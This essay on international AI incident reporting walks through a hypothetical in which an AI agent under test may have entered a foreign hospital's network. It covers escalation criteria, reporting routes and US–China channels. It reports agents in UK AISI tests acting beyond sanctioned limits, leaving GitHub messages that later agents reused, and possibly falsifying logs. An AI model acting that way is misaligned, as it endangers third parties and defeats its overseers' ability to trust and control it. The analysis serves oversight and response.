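Developers might still object. If no law requires a company to tell an institute anything, the company can respond to an unwelcome disclosure by withholding information next time. That is a serious risk for an institute that depends on companies for access to unreleased models, but it is a weak reason to withhold the four or five facts that the hospital needs. UK AISI named both developers in its public report on its own tests. A company that accepts being named in public has little reason to object to a private warning that contains less. To avoid surprising developers, institutes could also agree with each one in advance which facts they will send abroad without asking.

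The objection would be weaker still if institutes had the power to demand information. In the US, this looks some way off. Even the White House accord on superintelligence neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets a deadline for reports, according to the Delo opinion article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

### When does an incident need an international response?

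Besides knowing what is safe to share, an institute needs to decide which incidents are worth another country's attention. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this, which an assessor works through in order. The result is "escalate" if the incident calls for an international response, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, or no action.

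The paper identifies who holds the data for some of the criteria. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the kind of evidence each criterion requires.

| Criterion | Result | Data needed | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | No action if it clearly did not | Activity logs | Developer, tester or the platform running the agent |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue, since the framework excludes no field | How people were using the system | Its operator |
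| 3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have the weights of a dangerous model escaped, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate immediately | Transcripts, security logs, proof of control | Mostly the developer |
| 4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together | Incident records from several companies | In most cases nobody yet |
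| 5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm? | Escalate | Damage, injuries, stolen data | Victims and local authorities |
| 6. Has it harmed two or more countries, or is harm still spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert, depending on whether containment requires action abroad and whether the harm is permanent | Reports from each country, lists of connected systems | Governments and developers |
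| 7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Long-term effects | Affected governments, often much later |
| 8. Was it a near-miss that could have been severe, and could it happen elsewhere? | Alert | What went wrong and which other systems share the weakness | Tester, developer and other users of the model |

Under criterion 3, the assessor does not wait for confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that when harm may be severe and irreversible and time to intervene is short, a developer can often see the danger but not what happens to the victims. California's rules, by contrast, require a report on stolen weights only after the theft has caused death or injury, and the developer might never learn of that harm.

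Criterion 4 would be the hardest to apply. The assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a similar pattern of use, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. A single company can reliably check only for shared technical causes. The paper concludes that checking for the other two would require a central body with incident data from several companies, and no such body exists.

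Another problem is that, for most types of incident, developers see the early signs but have the least institutional incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm do not see those signs. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can see which evidence at each stage and letting those people decide whether to escalate. For an intrusion like the one in the hospital case, that would be whoever can read the agent's commands.

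Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as no action. Their results suggest that the criteria are hard to apply consistently even without time pressure, so a tester working alone at night would probably do no better. Criterion 2 excludes no field, yet they discard a case of military targeting because it is military. They also give conflicting explanations for escalating a case in which users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people. In one passage they write that the combined harm was severe enough, and in another that it was not and that the case escalated because it crossed borders.

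### The criteria in the hospital case

The tester's log shows an agent issuing commands, so AI was clearly involved and criterion 1 is easy to assess. But the assessor is supposed to record only how confident they are that AI contributed to the incident. The form also needs a field for the tester's doubt that there was an incident at all, since the hospital may be a mock-up.

What happens next depends mainly on whether the agent is still running.

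| What the tester knows | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm that the agent has stopped | Escalate under criterion 3 |
| The agent has stopped, but nobody knows whether it entered the hospital | Alert under criterion 8, or escalate if the assessor assumes the worst |
| The agent has stopped, and the hospital confirms an intrusion but no serious harm | Alert under criterion 8 |
| The hospital confirms that a patient died because of the intrusion | Escalate under criterion 5 |
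| The hospital was a mock-up and the agent never left the test network | No action |

Criterion 3 covers the developer's ability to stop the system, but here the tester is running the agent and may be the one who can shut it down. The tester should therefore first check whether the agent has stopped. This usually takes minutes and limits the damage whatever the answers to the other questions.

The result in the second row is uncertain because two parts of the paper are in tension. Assessors using the flowchart must decide whether severe harm "has occurred", and nobody knows whether it has. But Gomez and colleagues also want assessors to treat severity as provisionally high when the consequences are unclear and may be irreversible. They define D as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). The assessor starts with the highest value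 of D that the first report allows, and lowers it as evidence arrives.

They estimate D separately for stopping the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the wider consequences for society. In the hospital case, D might be near 0 for stopping the agent but near 1 for the wider consequences if the agent has published patients' records. The second estimate would justify escalation until the hospital has checked its servers.

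The argument for starting high comes from environmental economics. If an action may do permanent damage, it is worth giving something up to keep other options open until more is known. This is a good argument for sending a warning, but acting on a warning can also do harm that nobody can fully reverse. If the hospital disconnects its systems, a patient may miss treatment. Assuming the worst should therefore determine how quickly the tester writes to country C, but not how drastically the hospital responds.

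Under criterion 6, the assessor counts only countries that have suffered confirmed harm. The agent ran in country A, its developer is in B and the victim is in C, so only C counts. Oddly, an obviously international incident therefore does not escalate on that ground. An alert might be all the hospital needs, if somebody delivers it, but Gomez and colleagues leave it to later work to decide which institutions would be responsible.

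### What can an institute write before it has analysed anything?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework for AI incidents. According to McGregor, whose database helped lay the framework's foundations, it prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards. The OECD's definitions are useful for raw reports because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, they separate an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The hospital case is a hazard until somebody confirms harm. An exchange that accepted only incidents would exclude most early notices. Accepting both would let institutes change the label later.

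The next table suggests when the tester could fill in each part of a notice to another country.

| Field | When the tester can fill it in |
|---|---|
| Apparent victim, server address, time | Immediately, from the log |
| Model and version | Immediately |
| Type of evidence, such as an alert or a command log | Immediately |
| Reference number for the test run | Immediately |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Usually within minutes |
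| Whether the victim is on the list of mock-ups | Within minutes |
| Whether the same model did this in the institute's other runs | Hours or days, depending on the number of runs |
| Whether the agent got in, and what it took | After the hospital checks its servers |
| Severity | After the hospital replies |
| Whether other institutes have seen the same behaviour | After they reply |
| Cause and motive | Perhaps weeks later, and possibly never with confidence |

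According to AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Following that advice here would put the victim, address and time at the top of the form, because the hospital can act on them but can do very little with the agent's motive.

Institutes can start exchanging reports before they agree on a form for every kind of AI harm. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they have decades of experience coordinating warnings about software flaws and because companies are less likely to see the reports as evidence for lawsuits. He adds that governments should label such data as security data, since people who study other AI harms need different information. The hospital case would fit a security form, but a report of agents leaving secret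 messages for one another might not.

### Which route should the report take?

The tester's institute could write to the institute in country C, if there is one. It could send the report to a central clearing house, an office that collects reports from many countries and forwards them to those concerned. Or it could ask its own intelligence service to pass the report to a foreign partner. No such clearing house exists yet, so its column describes what one could offer.

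| | Institute to institute | Central clearing house | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast between people who know each other, but perhaps not at night | Fast if staff forward notices without checking them, slow if they verify first | Fast between established partners, but the release may need approval |
| Technical skill | High at the best institutes, since staff can read transcripts and repeat the test | Depends on its staff; it could compare reports from many sources | Strong on intrusions, perhaps weaker on model behaviour |
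| Secrecy | Varies between members | One office would hold many countries' secrets | Highest |
| Legal authority | Usually depends on companies' cooperation | Would need an agreement between governments | Legal powers to collect and share, with strict limits on onward use |

Institutes are best placed to understand the behaviour. After UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the British technology secretary said many other countries were keen to learn from its work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Their interest suggests that the expertise is concentrated in a few places. Funding is uneven too. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US testing body at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million.

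Members may also differ in how well they protect secrets, though their budgets are a poor measure of this. Each additional recipient of a transcript increases the chance of a leak, which is a reason to send the sensitive parts to fewer members. It is not a reason to withhold the hospital's address from every member.

A more basic weakness is that most institutes exist to test models and do research, not to handle emergencies. Even if country C's institute reads the message immediately, it probably can't order a hospital to close an account or preserve its logs. It would have to call the national cyber response team, which the tester's government could have called directly. Many countries also have no institute in the network, whose members cover 35 countries, counting all 27 in the EU.

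A clearing house would make it easier for members to reach one another. Ten members exchanging reports directly need 45 links, while a clearing house needs ten, and each new country adds only one. Its staff could also make the comparison that criterion 4 requires, noticing when reports from three countries describe the same test run or when different companies' models have begun to misbehave in the same way. But if the staff insisted on confirming each report before forwarding it, they would delay warnings when the hospital most urgently needs them. The nuclear convention avoids this by having the International Atomic Energy Agency forward governments' notices immediately.

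Intelligence services offer the most secrecy, and the UK and Canada have already chosen Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Those channels reach only four of the network's ten members. Originator control could also prevent C's intelligence service from passing a warning to the hospital. This route suits a report whose details would help an attacker, or one that suggests a foreign state was directing the agent.

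The tester does not have to send the whole report by one route. A sensible division would be:

- The victim, address, time and main doubt go to country C's cyber response team at once, with a copy to C's institute if it has one.
- The model version and a short description of the behaviour go to other institutes, so they can check their own test runs.
- The method of escape and the full transcript go to a few trusted partners, through intelligence channels if necessary.

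All of these messages should carry the same reference number, to prevent circular reporting.

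## Can rivals send each other unconfirmed warnings?

Rival governments have warned each other before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about certain nuclear incidents, including unexplained ones. In 2024 the United States told Iran and Russia about planned terrorist attacks without showing its evidence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but by late November neither government appeared to have published rules for using it.

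The hospital case becomes harder if countries A and C are rivals. C's officials may suspect that the intrusion was a deliberate attack and that the warning is part of it. A's officials will worry about how much the warning reveals.

### How the US–China channel came about

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. China's foreign ministry announced a new dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

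On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

By 25 September, the last day of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China had agreed to a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident and quoted its science adviser, Michael Kratsios,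 who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reports of an incident involving a military AI system might therefore go through a different line from the AI safety channel.

Trump and Xi were supposed to take the next step in Shenzhen, where they met on 19 November. Bessent had said the talks were meant to establish a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times'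 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent's main news from Shenzhen was about military AI. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these accounts says that the incident channel had opened. Two offices could have quietly exchanged contact details, but a hospital or an AI company would not know that the channel existed.

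The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their meeting in Shenzhen is mildly encouraging because it went ahead three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. But a suspected attack would test a channel much more severely than a trade dispute does.

### What did Elmgren and Koh propose?

Two months before Bessent's announcement, Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, outlined a channel of this kind for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They called their recommendations provisional. The main ones are that the channel should be:

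- voluntary, with no enforceable commitments and no special advantage for either side
- run by civilian agencies, because political rows are especially likely to disrupt military contacts
- limited to technical facts, and closed to attribution, intelligence exchange and arguments about AI governance
- in regular use between emergencies, so that it still works when one happens

They also want both governments to recognise the channel formally and renew it, so that it does not depend on the goodwill of a few officials.

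The US State Department could run the American side of the channel with technical help from CAISI, which already deals with the leading developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the political leadership. The Cyberspace Administration might lead, since the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise. Diplomats alone could deliver the hospital warning but might not be able to answer C's questions about it.

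Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. The tiers draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing, reporting and response, but Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a legal duty.

China has sometimes asked for concessions in return for joining bilateral arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk, and they see signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have made the Trump administration more concerned about advanced AI, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also argues for regular exchanges between technical experts that require no concessions from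 either side.

The rule against attribution should discourage a government from blaming its rival but let it admit responsibility. Officials in both countries would stop answering a line that mostly carried blame. But the most useful thing country A can tell a rival is often that the agent was its own. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wonders how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack. A message that omitted where the agent came from could hardly give that assurance.

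In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger arrangement. The two governments would develop shared definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modelled on the maritime safety talks between the two countries' armed forces, and would include military officials and industry representatives as well as diplomats. The reviews would be valuable because a government could use them to explain a false alarm it had sent. But setting up several subgroups and lead agencies would take longer than setting up a phone number and agreeing on a form.

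### What have the two governments left open?

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before it requires a notice. In VOA's report on the channel, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

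*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would have governments report an incident within 48 hours if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

| Question | What the governments have said | What others suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The US proposal covered incidents that could affect national security; the agreement contains no published definition | Unauthorised access (Triolo), serious harm (Chan), numerical thresholds (*Incident reporting*) |
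| Who sends and receives messages? | Nothing published | Foreign ministries with technical agencies (Elmgren and Koh); AI safety institutes or new regulators (Triolo) |
| How soon must a government write? | Nothing published | Within 48 hours of the incident (*Incident reporting*) |
| What does a message contain? | Nothing published | Technical facts on a shared template (Elmgren and Koh) |

These choices would decide whether the hospital warning was sent. Triolo's trigger would cover a confirmed intrusion, and the tester could send an early notice if the rules also accepted suspected intrusions. Under Chan's trigger, the tester would have to know that the hospital had suffered serious harm. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response, so a strict reader might exclude an intrusion at a single hospital.

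The 48 hours run from the incident, so the deadline could pass before anyone knew about it, as it could under one reading of California's law. Even counted from discovery, 48 hours is far too long if the agent is still inside the hospital.

The channel also depends on what each government learns from its own companies. Triolo thinks both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Elmgren and Koh agree that better domestic reporting would help, but would start building the channel now because it will take time. They are probably right, since setting up a contact point requires few resources. But without a clear federal duty to report, the State Department could have a working line to Beijing and still not know that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems.

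### Did earlier crisis lines work?

China's record with crisis lines is discouraging. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. A call on the Defense Telephone Link, a separate line between the defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice. China left the link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

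China-US Focus cites this history when it calls an AI incident hotline "of questionable value". The history does suggest that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans in the first hours of a crisis, perhaps because they need instructions from their leaders or want to show displeasure. An AI channel that relied on a phone conversation could fail for the same reasons.

A written warning requires less of the recipient, because C's officials can read it, search the hospital's records and say nothing to A until their leaders have decided on a position. The sender would still not know whether anyone had read the message, so the two sides should at least agree to test the line regularly and find any fault before an emergency.

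In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which carried written messages. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk. The agreement requires these unconfirmed reports because waiting to identify an object could delay the warning too long.

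The 1971 agreement is a closer precedent for AI than most intelligence warnings, since the country that sends the notice may be the one whose weapon is out of control. That country must also do everything it can to make the weapon harmless. The equivalent for an AI incident would be to stop the agent and say so. The 1986 nuclear convention similarly requires countries to notify others, but about radioactive releases.

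In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres opened the following year and exchange notices required by arms control agreements, such as announcements of missile launches. This gives the staff regular practice, which Elmgren and Koh want for an AI channel. They also suggest copying the structure of the American centre, which has a director from the State Department and a military deputy. An AI centre could have a deputy from CAISI.

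A link set up for accidents can also be used to make accusations. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents, and American newspapers later reported that the Obama administration had used the link in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the presidential election. The complaint may have been justified, but Elmgren and Koh would send that kind of message by another route.

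The American and Soviet governments had strong reasons to keep their lines working, because a misunderstanding could have destroyed both countries. Few AI incidents so far have been that dangerous. Chinese and American officials may therefore feel freer to ignore a channel for AI warnings, at least until an incident frightens them both.

### What did the United States tell Iran and Russia?

US intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" that can apply even to rivals. Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn* (2015), requires an agency to warn the intended victims, or the people responsible for protecting them, when it acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The victims do not have to be American. When officials are unsure whether a threat meets this standard, they should favour warning unless there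 are grounds for a waiver.

An agency can waive the duty to warn if, for example, the victim already knows about the threat or a warning would endanger the agency's sources. If it has no other way to protect its sources, it can also deliver the warning anonymously, without handing over its files.

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people at a ceremony for General Qassem Soleimani in the Iranian city of Kerman. The Islamic State group claimed responsibility. Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat inside the country. American officials said the warning had been early enough and specific enough about the location to be of some use. They did not publish the message or the intelligence behind it.

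It is unclear what Iranian officials did with the warning. They had reason to be suspicious, since the United States had killed Soleimani in 2020 and a warning about his memorial might have looked like an attempt to disrupt it. Or they may have believed the warning and failed to find the bombers.

On 7 March 2024, the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid them for 48 hours. The United States also warned the Russian authorities privately. On 19 March, President Putin said the public warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were intended to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow.

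The two sides disagree about how useful the private warning was. The Washington Post reported that American officials had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target, while the heads of two Russian intelligence services called the information general. Each side had something to gain from its version, and neither has published the message. The New York Times reported that American officials had shared only what they thought necessary because they feared exposing their sources and methods.

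The 48-hour limit in the public alert may also have done harm. The attack came 15 days after the alert, and anyone who took the limit literally would have stopped worrying on 9 March. A sender can avoid this by saying when it will write again and whether the danger continues.

Both of these warnings failed to prevent an attack, but warnings that succeed attract less attention. In December 2017, Putin thanked Trump for CIA information that both governments said had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. Relations were somewhat better then than in 2024, when Russia dismissed an American warning.

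The duty to warn would be an awkward basis for a warning in the hospital case. It applies to intelligence agencies, and a tester at CAISI does not work for one. It also concerns intentional violence, but an agent that entered a hospital's network might endanger patients without any human intending to harm them. US officials could write a broader rule for AI incidents, and should probably do so before they need it.

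A more important difference is that the United States was warning about someone else's plot in the Kerman and Moscow cases, while country A would be warning about its own test. This makes the warning somewhat easier to believe, since governments rarely invent embarrassing accidents, but it does not prove that the incident was accidental.

### When should a government warn a rival early?

The best reason to write early is the danger that an accident will be misread. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that in a climate of deep mistrust "AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". *Incident reporting* argues much the same. C will find an explanation more convincing if it arrives before C has noticed anything than if it follows an accusation.

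Harm can also spread while country A is still investigating. If the agent in the hospital case has copied itself or the passwords it stole to other networks, each hour of analysis may give it time to reach another victim.

The arguments for holding a report are stronger between rivals than between allies, most obviously because the report could be a deception. A hostile government could invent an intrusion to make C's hospitals disconnect their systems, or to watch how C's investigators respond. It could also carry out a real attack and describe it as a failed test.

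C can protect itself fairly well against the first kind of deception by checking its own records before doing anything drastic. The second kind is harder to guard against, because a planned attack and a runaway agent can leave similar traces. But C can act on A's warning without accepting A's explanation. It can close the compromised account immediately and decide later whether it believes A. If A reports many such accidents, C will eventually suspect that they were deliberate.

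A warning can also expose what a country's AI systems can do. The full log might teach C a new way to break into computers or reveal the abilities of an unreleased model. This is a good reason to withhold the log, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact of the intrusion, because if the agent really got in, the hospital's servers already contain much of the evidence. Less respectably, intelligence officers in A might want to keep quiet about the weakness that let the agent in so that they can use it themselves.

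C could also use a warning politically by publishing it, demanding compensation or quoting it in a trade dispute. Putin used the American alert politically before the Moscow attack, although that alert was already public. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to keep notices confidential, but neither could force the other to keep that promise. A short message limits the damage because it contains less to quote.

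A's officials should compare this risk with the risk of staying silent. If C finds the intrusion first, it can publish the same facts and add that A concealed them. But if C would probably never find it, staying silent looks less risky, as it may have looked to OpenAI in the case of the Medicare breach. A has no legal reason to warn C if the channel is voluntary.

These arguments support early notice when A's own system may have caused harm in C and the harm could continue. They support holding back a report that accuses C or blames a third country for an attack on C. An accusation is harder to withdraw than a plain description of the effects, and it may not help C much more.

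A may not know at first which kind of report it has. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly adversarial incidents through other mechanisms, but an early log may not show whether an incident is adversarial. If officials had to settle this before using the channel, they would often use it too late. They should be able to report the effects immediately, even if they don't yet know the cause.

### How to describe the effects without the log

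Country A could send C something like this, with the hospital's name, the server address and a phone number below it:

"An AI agent in one of our tests may have entered this hospital's network at about 02:10 UTC today. The test did not call for this, and we have stopped the agent. We have not confirmed that it got in, or that the log refers to the real hospital rather than a practice copy. Please search the hospital's records for connections from the address below and keep what you find. We know of no reason yet to disconnect equipment that patients depend on. We will write again by 14:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. Our reference is 14."

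This message differs from a tearline for an ally mainly in admitting where the agent came from. Otherwise, C might find the connections and conclude that A had drawn attention to its own attack for some hidden purpose. The tester should write "we have stopped the agent" only after checking. If the agent is still running, that is the most important thing to tell C.

The message leaves out the model's name, the developer, the prompts, the commands and how the agent left the test network. None of these would help the hospital in the first hour. The address reveals a little about A's test network, but a real intrusion would have left it in the hospital's records anyway, and A can stop using it afterwards. If organisations in C run the same model, they may later need its name, and the developer in country B could give it to them directly.

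C will probably ask for the log. A can decline and still answer questions about effects, such as whether the agent created an account, changed a file or copied patients' records. If A says "It may have created an account at 02:14", the hospital learns what to remove but not how the agent got in. The tester should label these answers as unconfirmed too, since the agent may have falsified its log.

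The requests are deliberately modest, so C does not have to trust A very much to act on them. Searching and preserving records takes some staff time at the hospital and does little harm if the warning is false. A request to shut down the network would require far more trust, and C's officials would be right to ask for better evidence first.

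## How much should be checked before a report is sent?

The tester in country A can finish some checks in minutes, while others take weeks. How many to wait for depends on how fast the harm is growing and how much damage a false alarm would do.

### Which checks come first?

The table lists the checks from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for an intrusion like the one in the hospital case.

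| Check | Time | Does it need the developer? | Can an agency in country C do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the log authentic? | Minutes | Not if the tester has its own monitoring | Only partly, by looking for contradictions in its copy |
| Was it a test, and was the target real? | Minutes | Only if the developer ran the test | It can confirm that the hospital exists, but not what the tester built |
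| Which model was it? | Minutes for the tester, perhaps days for a victim | Yes, if the victim's records are the only evidence | Rarely |
| Does the victim's record agree? | Hours | No | Yes |
| Does the behaviour recur? | Days | Yes, for an unreleased model or one with its filters off | Only with a released model |
| Why did it happen? | Weeks or longer | Yes | No |

The tester can check whether anyone, including the agent, has falsified the log by comparing it with a record the agent could not edit, such as alerts from a separate network monitor.

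An AI's behaviour during a test can still put people in danger. UK AISI's runs were all tests, but the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so some of their targets were real.

A report should also say which safeguards were off, as well as naming the model. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and says nobody can buy the models in that configuration. A foreign agency that heard only the model's name might worry unnecessarily about every hospital that uses it.

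In the British case, GitHub, the software-sharing site affected by the agents' activity, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. It also helped to remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, and they read the remaining transcripts over the following hours and days. When the institute published its account, it still could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If it had waited for that answer, it would have told GitHub much later. METR's investigators needed until late August to explain the July attack on Hugging Face.

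### Why is a failed reproduction weak evidence?

If each run independently has a chance r of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The behaviour appeared in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a partner needs 27 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once and 36 for a 95% chance.

The 8.2% combines seven models that behaved very differently. AISI's counts allow separate estimates for two of them.

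| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Runs needed for 90% | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 80 | 104 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 27 | 36 |

A partner who relied on the combined rate and tested GPT-5.6 Sol 27 times would have only about a 54% chance of seeing an incident. That figure is uncertain because the estimate for this model depends on a single run. The absence of incidents among the other five models is not very reassuring, since 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%.

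The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same, neither of which was quite true. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misbehaviour in one run therefore made it more likely in others. A partner who repeats the challenge now would not find those messages, would probably use corrected prompts, and might have a version of the model with its filters on, so a clean result would be weak evidence about what happened in July.

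Clean runs are still some evidence against a report. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50% chance that a model misbehaves at the 8.2% rate and a 50% chance that it never misbehaves. A model that misbehaves at that rate would still produce ten clean runs in a row 43% of the time, so seeing ten lowers the partner's estimate that it misbehaves from 50% to 0.43/1.43, or 30%. After 27 clean runs, the estimate falls to 9%.

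Repeated test runs measure the model's general tendency, which matters most to its other users. The hospital needs to know what one agent did last night. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs may have done so in that run, and the hospital's server records are much better evidence of that than another thousand runs. Testers should therefore warn the hospital before trying to reproduce the behaviour.

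### When should the tester send the report immediately?

The tester can send the report now or hold it until analysis has confirmed or refuted it. A simple rule for choosing needs four estimates:

- p, the chance that the report is true
- B, the harm that an early notice would prevent, compared with a notice sent after the analysis
- F, the cost of a false alarm, such as staff time and disrupted treatment
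- E, the cost of exposing the source

If the report is true, sending it now gains B. E makes no difference in that case, because the tester would expose the source anyway by sending the report after the analysis. If the report is false, sending it now costs F + E, whereas holding it costs nothing because it never leaves the building. On average, sending now is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)(F + E), which rearranges to:

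p > (F + E) / (B + F + E)

B, F and E can be in any unit, such as hours of disruption or thousands of pounds, as long as all three use the same one. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Situation | B | F | E | Send now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may still be in the hospital's network | 50 | 4 | 1 | 9% |
| The harm is slow, so an early notice prevents little of it | 2 | 4 | 1 | 71% |
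| As in the top row, but with a shorter notice | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.3% |

In the urgent case, the tester should send the report even if it is probably false. The 17% estimate that C's analysts reached earlier after one weak report would be more than enough to justify sending it. The Frontier Model Forum's request for time to analyse is much more persuasive when the harm is slow, and the tester should then usually finish the analysis first.

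The shorter notice has a lower threshold because it gives the hospital less to do and reveals less about the test. The 2.3% figure is correct only if the shorter notice prevents as much harm as the full report. That is plausible if the notice includes the server address and the time, but not if the tester has removed them. Even if it prevented only 12 units of harm instead of 50, its threshold would still be just 9%.

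The tester does not need precise figures. In the urgent case, the threshold falls from 17% to 5% as B rises from 25 to 100, so an estimate of 30% for p is high enough across that range. The estimate matters more when it is close to the threshold, and the tester should be careful not to raise it because of circular reporting.

The rule assumes that the analysis gives the right answer. Waiting is less attractive if the analysis can be wrong. Suppose the analysts wrongly dismiss a fifth of true reports and wrongly confirm a fifth of false ones, and that a late warning about a real intrusion would still prevent 30 units of harm.

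- If the report is true, sending it now gains the original 50 plus a fifth of the 29 units that the late warning is worth after subtracting E, making 55.8.
- If the report is false, sending it now costs only 4 units more than waiting, because a fifth of the time the analysts would have sent it anyway.

The threshold falls from 9% to 4/59.8, or 6.7%.

### How long is a check worth waiting for?

The tester can also make one or two quick checks before sending. In the urgent case, suppose the 50 units of harm build up evenly over ten hours, and the tester thinks there is a 30% chance the intrusion is real. Each hour of delay adds 5 units of harm if the intrusion is real, or 1.5 on average.

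Looking through the list of mock-up hospitals takes five minutes, and the delay causes a loss of about 0.1 units. If half of all false reports involve a hospital on the list, the check avoids a false alarm 35% of the time and prevents a loss of 1.75 units on average. The tester should therefore look at the list first.

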